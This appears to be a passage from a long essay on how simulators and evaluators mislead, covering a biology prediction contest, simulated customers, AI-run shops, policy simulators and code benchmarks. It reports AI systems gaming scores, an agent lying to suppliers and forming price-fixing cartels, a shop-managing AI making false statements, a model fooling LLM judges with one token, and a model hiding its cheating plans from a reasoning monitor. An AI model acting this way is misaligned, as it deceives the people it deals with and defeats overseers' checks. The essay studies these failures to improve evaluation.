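Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, worked out the general case. Let *p* be the prediction, *t* a measured response and *c* the multiplier. When *c* is large, the distance between them is

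*c* Σ|*p*ⱼ| − Σ sign(*p*ⱼ) *t*ⱼ.

The first term is the same for every measured response, so only the second affects the ranking. It depends on whether the model predicted the right direction for each gene, and genes with large real changes count the most.

A test of this on real data used measurements from a leukaemia cell line as predictions for the stem cells. The score was barely above 0.5 with the contest's distance and close to 0.8 with a measure that compares direction but not size. Exaggerating the predictions helped, but giving each one the correct overall size didn't help much, because a weak response is close to almost any moderate prediction.

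Liu and colleagues came third in the contest with a model that used this scaling. They argue that it isn't hacking because it follows from the geometry of the distance. They have a point, since scaling can't create information about direction, and a model that predicted directions at random would gain nothing from it. But the scaled numbers are useless as predictions of how active each gene will be, and would badly mislead a biologist who took them literally. Liu and colleagues suggest using a score that ignores size, or fixing the size of each prediction before scoring it.

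### Why the error score stopped mattering

Mean absolute error did little to discourage exaggerated predictions, because any model that did worse than the baseline on it received a zero, and almost every model did. A prediction slightly worse than the baseline therefore scored the same as one far worse. The organisers chose this rule to avoid penalising a model for one weak score when it might do well on the others.

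LaPierre, a contestant, reports in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that the winning model had the lowest error in the top ten, but that its error was still more than 37 times the baseline's. If Arc had allowed negative scores for error, every model in the top 50 would have had a negative overall score.

With the penalty gone, contestants found cruder tricks. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) describes how some people transformed random data and outscored the best models. Contestants submitted their own untreated cells for comparison, so they could put the treated and untreated cells on different numerical scales, and nearly every gene would appear to have changed. Arc blocked this, but *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* (Chu) describes getting around the block by setting the untreated cells close to zero.

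Chu's team also raised its differential expression score to 0.239, more than double the baseline, using almost no biology. Arc had told contestants how many cells survived each treatment and how much RNA they contained. The team used this to estimate how many genes had changed, then listed that many genes, starting with the most active ones in untreated cells. Even a perfect model couldn't have scored close to 1. LaPierre split the real cells for each treatment into two halves, used one half to predict the other, and scored only about 0.39. Many of the "changed" genes were barely active, and random noise had moved them up or down.

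The scoring code also had a bug that, for a time, made the discrimination score ignore the direction of changes. When Arc fixed it, one of Chu's entries fell from 9.4 points to 5.8. Organisers need to check their evaluator's code as they would a simulator's.

Arc didn't want to change the rules midway, so it added a separate prize for the best average rank on seven measures. Altos Labs, a biotechnology company, won it. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PRiMeFlow*, compare the company's later model with three top entries in that category:

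| Model | Discrimination | Differential expression | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRiMeFlow | 0.747 | 0.228 | 0.086 |
| xBio | 0.811 | 0.305 | 0.770 |
| Mean Predictors | 0.741 | 0.305 | 6.723 |
| Shippers | 0.699 | 0.354 | 0.231 |

PRiMeFlow and Mean Predictors are almost equal at telling responses apart, but their errors differ by a factor of 78.

### Models against simple baselines

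Evidence that complicated models were adding little had appeared before the contest ended. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models, five of them "foundation models", which learn from very large general collections of cell data. In one test, the models predicted the effects of activating two genes together. All seven had larger errors than a baseline that added up the effects of activating each gene alone.

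In a second test, on genes whose effects the models hadn't seen, no model capable of making such predictions did consistently better than predicting the average response. The best method was a simple linear model trained on data from the same kind of experiment in another cell line. The study covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells. *Systema*, which used ten datasets, also found that simple averages did about as well as established methods.

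In the contest, LaPierre's regression model came 38th but ranked first on one of the seven measures. His earlier deep-learning models had done worse. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes a method from 1970 that briefly led the table and finished 15th. The winners used deep learning, but they also gave their model each gene's average activity and how often it had changed in the training data. They said AI alone didn't consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three scores.

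Defenders of deep learning reply that the tests favour predicting the average response. This prediction avoids large errors but misses whatever is distinctive about each gene. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) cites work in which giving more weight to errors on the genes that respond makes the average score badly and real predictors score well. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as unsettled. Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* presents a newer model that captures nearly 50% more biological signal than a simple average.

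*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six predictors and three simple baselines, and found that their ranking depended on the measure. When the test cells were chosen to be less like the training cells, the models' predictions overlapped 21% less with the 50 genes that actually changed most. The overall correlation between predicted and real changes fell by only 3%, and the average squared error slightly improved, so these usual scores barely reflected the models' decline in finding the affected genes. For new drugs, two models predicted the right direction of change about 81% of the time, but predicted changes less than a third of the real size.

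A model that correctly predicts the direction of an effect but not its size could help a biologist choose the next experiment, though it would be a poor guide to how strongly a drug will act.

### The 2026 contest

For the second contest, Arc replaced both the task and the scoring. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that contestants received no training set. They had to predict how six cell lines would respond when certain genes were turned down, given only the untreated cells and a list of those genes. Arc used three cell lines for the public leaderboard and held back the other three for the final test. The ranking combined six measures because a narrow score "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology".

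The new task was closer to what biologists need, since they can't easily experiment on many rare or diseased cells. But contestants could train on any other data, and most of the answers already existed in some form. The Chinese technology publication DeepTech reported the November results in *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). Of the 300 genes in the final test, 277 already appeared in a public experiment on one leukaemia cell line, and 298 in experiments on two other lines.

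The top five teams all started from such experiments and adjusted the results to the new cells. The gene-sequencing company Illumina won with 0.4399 points. It used its own Billion Cell Atlas, which Illumina (2026) says covers more than 200 cell lines, and gave more weight to the past experiments that seemed most relevant. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348. They had no laboratory or foundation model, but had cleaned and combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies. Xaira, a drug company, came third with 0.3263. It had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but still combined the model's output with existing experiments.

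Private data probably helped Illumina, but it also used different methods, so the contest can't show how much of its lead came from the data. The order of the teams from second to seventh place means little, because they were all within 0.0198 points of each other. Arc found that changing how a model turns average responses into individual cells could shift the score by 0.004, about twice the gap between third and fourth.

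Arc's analysis, as DeepTech reports it, also found that the leading models overestimate how similarly different cell lines respond when the same gene is turned down. The real responses have a similarity of 0.55, but the top ten models on the public leaderboard predicted 0.77 to 0.89, so they were largely carrying over what cells have in common and missing what is particular to each. The 2025 blog post *A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025* had suggested testing new models against a baseline that predicts the same change in every cell line. Arc's adviser David Burke said after the contest that models still add little to a real measurement from another cell line.

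The models also predicted too many changes. A typical treatment significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500. If a model can win by a wide margin while predicting more than ten times too many changed genes, the six measures probably don't penalise that mistake enough.

### Gaming or repair

Contestants may have gamed the first challenge. Two leading entries were named "Leaderboard Hacker" and "Hackathon Champion", and the top predictions described cells that couldn't exist. A funder looking only at the leaderboard would have learned very little about which models represented biology accurately.

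One could also say the contest worked as a test of the scores. Chu calls hacking an important exercise because it shows people what a proxy really measures. Within weeks, contestants had published the tricks, the mathematics behind one of them and several possible fixes. By the next year, Arc had a harder task and a broader set of measures.

The second reading is better for this contest, but it depended on unusual conditions. Arc had real measurements that no contestant could see, contestants had good reasons to publish their tricks, and nobody was treating patients based on the results. A company running a private search against its own simulator has none of these advantages unless it arranges them, and its optimiser produces no report of the faults it exploits.

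Adding more measures won't show whether the models are useful, either. All six measures compare predictions with the same kind of RNA experiment, and LaPierre asks what biologists would do with a better score. A laboratory could test whether a model is useful by choosing 50 experiments with it and another 50 by looking up results from the most similar cell line, then counting how many in each group led to a useful finding.

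## Simulating people and markets

Unlike cells in a drug experiment, people learn what a system rewards and change their behaviour. If the delivery firm starts refunding late parcels without checking the claims, some customers will report punctual parcels as late. A simulator fitted to records from before the refunds will miss this, because those records contain no such false reports.

People also differ, and some have no settled preference to predict. In experiments published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to compare a bet with a good chance of a small win and a bet with a small chance of a large one. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Similarly, the delivery firm might get one answer by asking customers whether they would pay £2 for an evening slot and another by offering the slot at checkout.

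### Simulated customers

Testing a customer-service agent on real people is slow, so developers usually have a second language model play the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test, the simulated customer has a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and the agent has a database and a set of company rules. The agent passes if it leaves the database in the right state.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people in the United States. They were in three separate groups, and each group worked through the same 165 airline and shop tasks with one agent, GPT-5.2, and then rated the conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer and measured how closely each resembled the people.

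Their index is the average of six numbers out of 100. Four describe behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives at once, how the customer handles uncertainty, and reactions to errors. For each feature, such as the share of turns with a polite phrase, they compare the model's rate *M* with the human rate *H*:

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

People were polite in 15.3% of their turns and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a score of 48. The fifth number compares the agent's success with simulated customers to its success with people, on tasks grouped by difficulty. The sixth compares the model's ratings of the conversations to people's ratings.

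The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. It scored lowest on communication style, at 45 against 87 for people. Outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Four models specially trained to imitate people scored between 47 and 67.

Real customers wrote much shorter messages than simulated ones, using three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In the air purifier task, a person gave details only when the agent asked for them and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote in full, friendly sentences and finished in three. When an agent made a mistake, people tended to repeat themselves or complain, whereas simulated customers often apologised and suggested something else.

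This makes the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. A developer relying on that simulator would expect a failure rate of 22% instead of 36%. The success rate was lower with the specially trained models than with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models followed the task instructions badly.

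The simulators also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%. The results of τ-bench's own check often differed from customers' judgments too. Customers considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passes. Customers may have been wrong in some of these cases, since they couldn't see the database and might have been happy with a refund that went to the wrong card.

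Because people talked to only one agent, the study can't show whether tests with simulated customers at least rank agents in the right order, as some robot simulators nearly do. Using simulated customers to train agents is riskier than using them to rank agents, because an agent that practises on patient customers who volunteer their details gets no practice with impatient ones who don't.

Better instructions may not be enough to fix the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and express doubt. The share of its turns that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share that were uncertain rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

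### Errors that an average hides

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. With a simulated customer, a GPT-4o agent had failed all five attempts at each of the hardest tasks and passed all five at each of the easiest. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then took the simulated customer's place and tried the tasks with the same agent.

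The agent's average success rate was 50% with simulated customers, because of how the researchers chose the tasks, and 45.2% with Americans. The gaps were larger when tasks were grouped by the agent's success rate with simulated customers, averaging 15.1 percentage points across all levels. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0% of Americans.

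Chance probably explains some of the error on the hardest tasks. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so a few of those tasks were probably easier than they looked. But chance doesn't explain the 39.0% well. The average success rate across the shop tasks was about 68%, so chance would more likely have pushed that result above 60% than below it.

The errors also depended on who was talking. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates for the same two groups were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second comes from only 22 people. The differences between countries weren't statistically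 significant. A company that tested only with simulated customers would get a single success rate and wouldn't learn that its agent served some people much worse.

Improving an agent using simulated customers might also fix the wrong faults. Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the human ones. In 62% of the failed conversations with people, the customer had made the mistake, for instance by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A better agent might catch more of these mistakes, but simulated customers make fewer of them.

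People also differ from simulated users in open-ended tasks. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones, all about travel, recipes, gifts or learning a skill. Except when choosing gifts, simulated users were more likely to ask for a complete plan at once, while people tended to work one out step by step.

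### Stand-ins for survey respondents

Social scientists have tried using language models to answer surveys. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real Americans, including their age, race and party, and had it predict how they voted in three presidential elections. The correlation between predicted and real votes was at least 0.9. But someone who knows a voter's party can usually guess the vote, so this was a fairly easy test.

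A simulator can predict a group's behaviour accurately without accurately predicting what each member will do. Suppose 60 of the delivery firm's 100 customers prefer morning deliveries. A simulator that picks 60 customers at random and labels them "morning" gets the total exactly right, but it labels only about 52 people correctly. A simulator that labels everyone "morning" gets 60 people right but predicts a total of 100. The first would help the firm decide how many vans to send out in the morning, but neither would help it decide which customers to visit then.

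Simulated survey answers can have the right averages but still misrepresent how people's traits relate to their opinions. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT reproduced Americans' average feelings towards social and political groups fairly well, but its answers varied too little. They also used the answers to estimate how traits such as age relate to those feelings. About 48% of the estimates differed significantly from those based on real people, and nearly a third of these had the wrong sign. A campaign that used the simulated answers to decide whom to contact could easily choose the wrong people.

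Language models simulate people more accurately when given more information about each person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model correctly predicted about 69% of their answers to a long-running social survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer about 81% of the time, so the model matched their original answers 85% as well as they did. When the model had only a few demographic facts instead of the interview, that figure fell to 71%.

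A larger set of tests gave less favourable results. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues built models of individual people from their answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then compared the models' answers with those people's own answers in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the model's averaged about 0.2. Adding detailed personal data somewhat improved the models' predictions of how people differed from one another, but hardly improved their predictions of exact answers or group averages.

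The two results are compatible. If 80% of people give the same answer to a question, a model can match most of them without knowing anything about them, but this does not raise the correlation. The newer studies also covered topics less closely related to the personal data. The models tested are now old, and current ones may do better.

Models have done best at predicting the average effect of an experiment. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments involving about 105,000 people. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, and it was just as high for unpublished experiments that the model couldn't have read about. But the model usually overestimated the size of the effects. A charity could use such predictions to choose five promising messages out of fifty to test on people, but not to forecast how much money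 the best message will raise.

### A simulated shop and real ones

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has built a simulated shop and several real ones. In the simulator, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is its final bank balance. The research group Epoch AI notes that the simulator includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds.

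| Business | Manager | Customers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Simulated | Average final balance of $11,182 |
| Anthropic office shop, first phase, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic staff | Lost money |
| Anthropic office shops, second phase, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Anthropic staff | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| *Wall Street Journal* office shop | Claude | Journalists | Lost everything |
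| Andon Market, San Francisco, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at opening | The public | About $13,000 down within weeks |

The simulated result, from TechFeed, was the highest at the time. Andon Labs calculates that a good strategy could make about $63,000, but that figure isn't based on a person running the machine.

The table doesn't measure the simulation gap, because the models, goods and costs all differ. Opus 5 might have done better in San Francisco than Sonnet 4.6 did, and the vending machine simulation doesn't include a shop's rent. But the real shops had several kinds of failure that the simulated balance doesn't reflect.

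In the first office shop, Anthropic found that its staff could easily talk the model into discounts. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models and better tools. The model could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. These procedures seem to have helped more than adding an AI "chief executive", which approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The staff had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which probably made the shop look more robust than it was.

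Real customers can create situations that few people would think to put in a simulator. Futurism reports that an AI running a shop for *Wall Street Journal* journalists started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish before it went broke. At Anthropic, a customer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, and both AI managers were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures.

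Andon Market, which opened in April 2026, added rent, employees and passers-by. According to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), the shop's AI manager, Luna, had $100,000 and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna hired two sales assistants and kept ordering candles. The shop had no price tags, so customers had to ask Luna for each price over a phone. Mistakes in the staff schedule closed the shop for several days.

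Thirteen days after opening, Luna wrote in Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing, but growing revenue can still be far too low to cover costs. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports the early loss of $13,000 and Luna's estimate that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day, and one assistant at $23 an hour adds $184 for eight hours. If Luna meant $500 in sales, that leaves less than $70 a day to pay for the goods. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders told KTVU was unlikely. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a September report of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

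Luna also had trouble managing employees. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records that Luna made false statements about the shop and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes Luna dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after someone had to remind it of the rules it had written. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and sorts out their pay if Luna cancels a shift, so these mistakes did less damage than they would have in a business without that support.

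Another problem is that the simulator's score counts only money. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival offer and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but made less money. Price-fixing is illegal in the real world, and suppliers may stop dealing with a liar. Someone choosing a shop manager by its simulated balance might therefore choose the worse candidate.

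Andon Labs has used what it learned from real shops to improve the simulator, but that covers only failures somebody has already seen. Some also argue that part of what a business needs to know about a market doesn't exist until the business starts selling. A direct test would have several models run similar real machines for a few months each, then check whether they rank the same by profit as in the simulator.

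### Taxes and other policies

Governments often test a tax by applying the new rules to records from a sample of households. This shows who would pay more if nobody changed their behaviour. Suppose a city plans to charge delivery vans £5 to enter the centre, and 2,000 vans enter each day. A calculation that assumes no change in behaviour predicts revenue of £10,000 a day. If firms fill their vans better and make a quarter fewer trips, the city will collect £7,500.

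The city could estimate that response from past changes in the cost of driving, but the economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that such estimates may not hold when policy changes, because people formed their habits under the old rules. A rise of a few pence in fuel prices may not have changed how firms load their vans, but a £5 charge could make them buy cargo bikes.

*The AI Economist* (2020), by Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce, dealt with this by letting the simulated people learn as well. Workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. An AI planner set the income tax rates, and the workers adapted to each new tax by trial and error. Some learned to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their tax bills.

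The planner's score was total production multiplied by a measure of equality between 0 and 1. A tax that gave production of 1,000 and equality of 0.5 would score 500, and one that gave 900 and 0.6 would score 540. Preferring the second is a political judgement, and another government might reasonably reject it. The planner's taxes scored 16% higher than the best alternative, which used a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez.

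The researchers then had people play a version of the game online under different taxes. The AI's tax still worked reasonably well, but it lost most of its advantage on production and equality, the score it was designed for, and did about as well as the Saez formula. It did better than the formula on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. A real economy differs from the simulator much more than this game did, since it has employers, families, accountants and elections.

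The most convincing evidence for a policy simulator is an accurate forecast that its makers publish before anyone knows the result. In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues used surveys of commuters to predict that BART, a new railway around San Francisco Bay, would carry 6.3% of commuting trips. The official forecast was 15%, and the real figure was 6.2%. McFadden later said they had been lucky to come so close, so one success of this kind isn't enough evidence.

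Testing a simulator on past reforms is quicker, but a language model's training data may include how those reforms turned out. The test is fairer with reforms that came after the training data, or with unpublished trial results. The simulator should also beat a simple forecast, such as one that assumes people won't change their behaviour.

None of this shows that a particular new policy works, because a search tends to pick policies unlike any in the record. To find out, a government has to try the policy in some places, preferably chosen at random, and compare the results with those in places where officials do what they would otherwise have done. The trial has to last long enough for people to find the loopholes.

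A trial also has to cover enough people to change the market. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) studied a French scheme that helped young graduates find work, randomly varying the share of job seekers who got help across 235 areas. Those who got help were more likely to find stable jobs, but partly at the expense of job seekers in the same area who got none. A small trial that compared only these two groups would have counted a job that moved from one person to another as a gain.

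## Building the evaluator

Researchers could score the French job scheme by counting stable jobs, but each count took months. A system that learns from thousands of attempts a day needs a faster evaluator, and faster evaluators usually measure less of what people want. Software is the best place to see how much they miss, because developers have compared several kinds of evaluator on the same work.

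### A loophole in an exact checker

A proof checker needs no human judgement, but its main limitation is that it can't detect when someone has written down the wrong statement. Programs that score numerical problems can look just as exact but still have gaps.

In 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues looked for new mathematical constructions with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and keeps improving the best ones. In one search, which Tao describes on his blog, the aim was a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers usually store lengths only approximately, so the scoring program counted distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve then put many of the corners in almost the same spot. If four corners lie within a trillionth of a unit of one another, the scoring program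 treats them as equally far from any corner further away.

To avoid relying on rounded numbers, a scoring program can use exact arithmetic, or it can track the smallest and largest value that each length might have and give credit only for the worst case. Tao says that it took a fair amount of human effort to write scoring programs without such loopholes. This one was easy to see because anyone who drew the polygon would notice the corners piled up, but most searches produce results that are harder to draw.

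### Tests against maintainers

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results. It takes seconds to rerun, but it can't catch mistakes on other inputs or show whether the next developer will understand the code.

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI coding, has 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The AI system gets a written report of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix. It passes if its change satisfies tests that it can't see. In practice, a project's maintainers decide which changes to merge, meaning to accept into the project. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026), a study by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares their decisions with the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.)

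Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

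Even after this adjustment, the models' success rates were about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests (35 points without the adjustment), and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem, failures that tests are supposed to catch.

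The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions might remove many of the objections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do much better. So the result is good evidence that code can pass tests without being mergeable, but a poor guide to how often that happens today.

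### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

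That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left hardly any room for honest improvement.

However, models could score well by remembering answers, because the problems and their solutions are public. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some of them, in places word for word. A model trained on the original fix can reproduce the required function name. Higher scores near the top of the scale therefore increasingly reflected how much of the answers a model had seen in training, and OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark.

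OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark on which the best models' score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its problems were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the tests were too strict, but human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the problems was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

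### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a rubric

A rubric can cover qualities that are hard to test, such as whether a code change is readable. The most careful rubric for software is probably FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

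Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed one. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted share of the points, including points for style and readability. A model's score therefore can't be higher than the share of its changes that pass every blocker, and is usually lower.

The evaluator runs ordinary tests to check that the program works. The AI system must also write its own tests, which must fail on the original, faulty code, since a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault. Other checks limit which files the system may touch and how many lines it may add. A language model judges qualities these checks don't cover, such as readability.

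One task is to write a new function that prints warnings and use it everywhere in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of this warning would go there. This flaw is a blocker under the rubric.

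Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks from more projects, and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether a system told about a bug in only one place also fixes the same bug nearby.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
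| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The new version separates the models much better, widening the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 from 10 points to 28. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place in this table to fifth. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the company built it by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2 leads Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. The benefit of Cognition's training carried over completely, so the fall doesn't seem to be a sign that the company tuned SWE-2 to the old version. SWE-2 seems to have inherited its weakness on the harder tasks from Kimi K3.

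A rubric misses whatever its writers didn't think of, which shows when experts dislike work that scored well but can't name a criterion it failed. A rubric also encodes one person's taste. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted, so a different maintainer might well have chosen different blockers. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged. Some of these differences correct subtle mistakes, but they also suggest that the benchmark's standard is sometimes higher than the one maintainers apply in everyday work.

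### What training does to rubrics and judges

A rubric is fairly safe for comparing finished models but riskier for training them, because training searches for whatever raises the score. Suppose a rubric for medical answers gives a point for naming the right disease and deducts nothing for wrong ones. An answer that lists fifteen diseases will usually get the point, so training will lengthen the list. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiment, anyone watching only the rubric score would have kept training the model after it began to do worse on the separate medical test.

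A model acting as judge is faster than a person and can score almost any text, but factors unrelated to quality can affect its verdict. Developers can test for this by padding an answer or swapping the order of two answers, then checking whether the verdict changes.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yulai Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a stranger weakness, which appeared during a training run in which a judge compared each answer with the correct one. The model being trained began to reply with only an opening phrase, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", because the judge often marked it correct. Sometimes a single colon was enough. The researchers then trained a new judge on 20,000 extra examples of answers that broke off after the opening, all labelled wrong, and such replies almost never fooled it. This fixed the weakness they had found, but a model could still learn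 to exploit a different one in the next training run.

An experiment at OpenAI shows how a judge's verdicts can stop matching a model's real behaviour. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to shut down the test program before any test had run, which counted as a pass. A judge model caught most of this by reading the trained model's written reasoning, which often stated the plan outright. The researchers then penalised the model whenever the judge flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing down its plans but still cheated often, and the judge detected almost none of it.

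A developer can avoid this by keeping one judge out of training and using it only to monitor. The drawback is that when this judge detects a fault, the developer has to find and fix the cause, because training against the judge would make it useless as a monitor.

### People and measured outcomes

Expert panels notice things that nobody listed in advance, but they are slow and they disagree, as the 68% figure shows. A panel that can't agree about human work won't give an AI system a clear target.

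People can be misled as well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then had people judge their answers within a few minutes. Training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. Giving people more time would probably help, but it would make evaluation more expensive. If a panel's approval rises while results that someone can check afterwards don't improve, the panel may be being misled.

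A measured outcome is what the other evaluators are meant to predict. For software, it might be whether a team has to undo a change within six months. Noise makes small improvements hard to detect. If a team undoes 5% of its changes and a new AI system would reduce this to 4%, the team would need about 6,700 changes with the system and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An outcome can also miss harm that comes later or falls on somebody else. A result that reverses when researchers follow it for longer or count more people is a sign of such harm.

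For the delivery firm, it would make sense to score every plan by computer, have experienced drivers look at a few dozen, and measure customers' later orders for two or three.

### Learning to please the grader

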